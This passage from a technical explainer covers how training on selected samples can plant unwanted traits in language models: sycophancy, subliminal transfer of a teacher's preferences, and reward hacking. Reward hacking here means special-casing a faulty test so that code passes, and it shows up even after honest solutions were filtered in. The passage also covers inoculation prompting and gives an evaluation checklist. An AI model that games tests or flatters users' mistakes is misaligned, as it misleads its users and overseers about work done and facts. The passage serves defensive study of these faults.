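The most common result in all three datasets was a tie, so the preference for agreement is weak overall, and part of it is justified. However, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors choose between two models' answers, strongly favoured agreement with mistaken moral claims. The Community Alignment annotators, who came from five countries, slightly disfavoured it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise the possibility that a dataset in which users are mostly right could still teach a model to agree too readily, but they didn't train models on the datasets to test this.

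An automated judge can acquire the same fault from its instructions. In another experiment, the researchers asked Claude Opus to write grading rubrics for 20 values such as empathy and supportiveness. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, they trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO on a rubric that prioritised the value and, separately, on one that prioritised its opposite. After 1,000 steps, models trained to prioritise the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained to prioritise the opposites. The gap had been 0.3 points at step 10. This effect is small, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions.

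RLHF fits the same fault into its reward model and DPO fits it into the generator, so imitation does not cause any of this. A small $\beta$ exaggerates the fault in both methods, as in the earlier calculation about annotators who favour long answers.

### Traits of the model that wrote the samples

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pass a trait to another model through text that has no apparent connection with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe and repeat the procedure:

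1. A "teacher" model receives an instruction to love cats, then continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. A filter removes every completion that contains anything except such numbers and separators.
3. A "student" model trains on 10,000 of the remaining lists with the ordinary loss, without the instruction about cats.
4. The experimenters ask the student 50 questions about its favourite animal, 100 times each.

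Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and for four animals in Qwen2.5-7B. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments on the same Qwen model, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%, although a person reading the training data would have seen only numbers.

The original explanation depends on the teacher and student sharing a starting model. A simplified version goes as follows. Suppose that the teacher's weights differ from the starting model's by a small change $\Delta$, and let the matrix $J$ convert a small change in weights into the resulting change in number predictions. The teacher's predictions then differ from the starting model's by $J\Delta$. If a student with the same starting weights trains to reduce the squared difference, its first step is proportional to $J^\top J\Delta$. The overlap between this step and the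 teacher's own change is

$$\Delta^\top J^\top J\,\Delta = \|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0.$$

So if the teacher's change altered the number predictions at all, the student moves partly in the teacher's direction and may also acquire other effects of $\Delta$. A student with different starting weights has a different matrix, so the overlap could have either sign. In the cat experiment, the teacher has an instruction instead of new weights. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that such an instruction works much like a fixed vector added to the model's activations, and that the student learns a similar vector.

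A shared starting model makes the effect much stronger but isn't necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained thousands of small students and measured how likely each was to name the teacher's favourite animal. The table shows the share of students that were more likely to name it than every control student, and those students' median gain in percentage points.

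| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training text | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia model, one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

A few students with different starting weights still gained a lot, in one case 61 points. These results contradict *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), which argues that a shared starting point is required.

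Researchers also disagree about how fragile the effect is. Nief and colleagues attribute it to LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains small matrices added to the original weights. In their experiments, the effect was weak if these matrices were too small or too large, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they trained all the weights, though in a model with only 160 million parameters. The effect also depends on the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers had the same system prompt as in training. With an empty system prompt, it mentioned them in 12.9%.

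A developer who selects from the reference model's own samples has little to fear here, because there is no second model to inherit from. The risk comes from samples written by a close relative, such as an earlier fine-tuned version or a copy with a special instruction. RLHF avoids most of it because the generator trains on its own samples. In DPO, two answers from the same teacher share its traits, so their effects on the update should partly cancel. If the winners and losers come from different models, as in the Olmo 3 data, DPO moves toward whatever distinguishes the two models, wanted or not. (This follows from the DPO loss and still needs an experiment.)

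Unintended traits can also pass to the student when the training text is sampled from the student itself. Tang and colleagues tested a form of distillation in which the student generates ordinary text and is trained to match the teacher's probability for each next token. This passed on preferences more consistently than training on number lists did, and it took less training.

### Clean answers written under a bad instruction

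Training on selected samples can also spread a fault that the developer has removed from those samples. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, showed this with reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in a test or scorer instead of doing the task. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with several test cases, one of which was wrong. A correct program fails that test, so the only way to pass every test is to write an exception for the faulty case.

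The researchers instructed the model to pass the tests even if this required special exceptions, and it cheated 28% of the time. They then sampled ten solutions per problem and kept only honest ones. A language model checked the solutions, and a manual search found two or three cheats it had missed. This left 146 samples. They removed the instruction from these samples and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on them.

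After training on samples with the instruction removed, the model cheated significantly more often on new problems of the same kind than it had before training. When the samples included the instruction, it cheated less often than before. Both sets of samples contained the same honest solutions, so the difference came from removing the instruction.

The reasoning in the samples suggests why. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the selected samples, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. In some samples, it considered working around the faulty test but then wrote a correct program. Without the instruction, the training examples show the model raising such ideas unprompted.

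This can outweigh the effect of the honest endings. Suppose, for illustration, that a model considers satisfying the faulty test in 10% of its attempts and cheats in 40% of those, so it cheats in 4% of all attempts. Training on the selected samples raises the share of attempts with such reasoning to 50%. Because every sample ends honestly, training also halves the chance that this reasoning leads to cheating, to 20%. The model now cheats in 10% of its attempts. If it had considered satisfying the faulty test in 90% of its attempts before training, the same training would have lowered that share to 50% and the cheating rate from 36% to 10%.

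When Azarbal and colleagues trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's samples, cheating increased in GPT-4o and decreased in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often from the start. In every model, removing the instruction led to more cheating than leaving it in. Since the effect carried over to other models, subliminal signals can't fully explain it. Training on the programs without the reasoning would have been a more direct test. The study is also small, covering only one programming task and a multiple-choice version of it. Azarbal and colleagues say this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack rewards today.

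Reinforcement learning can have a related problem, because a reward for the final answer also reinforces all the reasoning before it, even if that reasoning is suspicious. But the model normally generates its outputs and trains on them under the same prompt, so the mismatch in this experiment arises only if the developer creates it. With DPO, suspicious reasoning should have less effect if it is equally common in the preferred and rejected answers.

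If the selected samples contain cheating, training on them can also affect the model's behaviour outside the trained tasks. Taylor and colleagues (2025) published a dataset of cheating answers called *School of Reward Hacks*. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on this dataset, and the model also gave some misaligned answers to unrelated questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on very similar answers without the cheating didn't have this effect. A developer who selects training samples with a flawed test is in effect building a similar dataset, and a reinforcement learning run that rewards cheating can produce one during training.

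### Changing the samples or the prompts attached to them

The simplest precaution is to train under the same instructions that produced the samples. If the samples have an unwanted trait that the developer can describe, a stronger option is inoculation prompting. The developer adds an instruction to the training samples that asks for the trait, then leaves it out when the model is in use. Tan and colleagues demonstrated this with training answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. After training with the added instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English without it but still often used capitals.

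The likely reason is that the instruction makes the trait unsurprising. If the model would open with flattery 2% of the time, a flattering opening in the training data has a loss of 3.9. If an instruction to flatter raises that probability to 90%, the loss is only 0.1, so training on that opening changes the weights little. Instructions that didn't describe the trait didn't stop the model from learning it.

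With the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", the models trained on *School of Reward Hacks* and two other datasets gave far fewer misaligned answers. They still learned the narrow behaviour in the data, including the cheating. The instruction has to describe that behaviour to prevent it too. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, tested this on the reward hacking data with a variant that also mixes in clean examples. The variant lowered a Qwen model's average score for gaming the metric from 0.78 without inoculation to 0.17, on a scale from 0 to 1. For sycophancy, the share of answers that affirmed a user's mistake fell from 30% to 18% in the Qwen model but barely changed in an OLMo model.

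Inoculation mostly hides a trait rather than removing it. After Africa and Holmes inoculated the Qwen model against reckless sports advice, 32% of its answers to general questions were misaligned when a user typed the inoculation prompt or something close to it. Their remedy replaces the English instruction with a newly trained token, which is deleted before release so that nobody can type it. This lowered the figure to 0.1%, but the method failed on sycophancy and harassment.

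The evidence on reinforcement learning is mixed. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models cheated on nearly every problem with the inoculation prompt and almost never without it. Africa and Holmes cite other work in which the protection was only partial. They also report that Anthropic used inoculation prompting in some high-risk training of Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup for Claude Mythos Preview.

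In recontextualisation, the model writes its samples under a prompt that discourages the fault, then trains on them under one that permits it. This is the reverse of the experiment with honest solutions. Tan and colleagues cite a study in which recontextualisation reduced the exploitation of flawed rewards in reinforcement learning.

All these prompts require the developer to know what to describe. For unknown traits, Tang and colleagues' results suggest that using a source model from a different family from the student's should weaken subliminal transfer, but the student will still copy the source's visible habits. Paraphrasing the samples may also help. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* cites experiments in which paraphrasing, or shuffling the numbers, destroyed the signal. But shuffling isn't reliable, since Pythia students kept 40% to 92% of the transfer when the numbers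 matched only the teacher's overall frequencies.

For faults that come from judges, Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend sorting the preference data by whether the user was right and rebalancing it before training. They haven't yet tested whether this makes the trained model less sycophantic.

### A checklist for the trained model

1. Ask a judge who took no part in the selection to compare the new model with the reference model. If an automated scorer chose the samples, use people, or at least a model from another family with different instructions. Give people time and sources to check factual claims, because persuasive falsehoods can mislead those who have neither. Read the answers on which the new judge and the original one disagree most.

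2. Repeat the comparison on prompts outside the training set. These should include new tasks of the same kind, where the cheating increased after training on honest solutions, and unrelated open questions, where emergent misalignment appears. Use both the system prompt from training and others, since a test with an empty prompt would have missed most of the effect in the wolf experiment. After inoculation, also try the inoculation prompt itself, with paraphrases and translations.

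3. Train a control model on randomly selected samples from the same source, with the same prompts, number of samples and settings. If a trait is more common in the selected model than in the control, selection probably increased it. If it is equally common in both but rarer in the reference model, it probably came from the source model or its instructions, and a second control without those instructions can separate the two. When selection was meant to remove a fault, the random samples will contain that fault, so the comparison with the reference model matters more. Repeat the training with freshly generated samples if possible, because Nief and colleagues found that the random seed for generating the data mattered much more than the one for training.

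4. Test for specific traits, starting with those that the judges, source model or instructions make likely.
   - For sycophancy, include users who are wrong and don't welcome disagreement. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found inappropriate agreement in 34% of answers to such users, compared with 14% for the most open ones. Adding a matching user profile just before the question raised the overall rate by 7 points.
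   - For reward hacking, use problems with a faulty test and read the reasoning as well as the solution.
   - For inherited preferences, ask about related traits too, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student may pick up a neighbouring trait instead of the teacher's own. If the developer trained with LoRA, the method in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* can look for acquired traits directly in the added weights, without the training data.
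   - Collect enough answers for the size of change that matters. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20% at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about 200 answers from each model. For a rise from 1% to 2%, the number is about 2,300.
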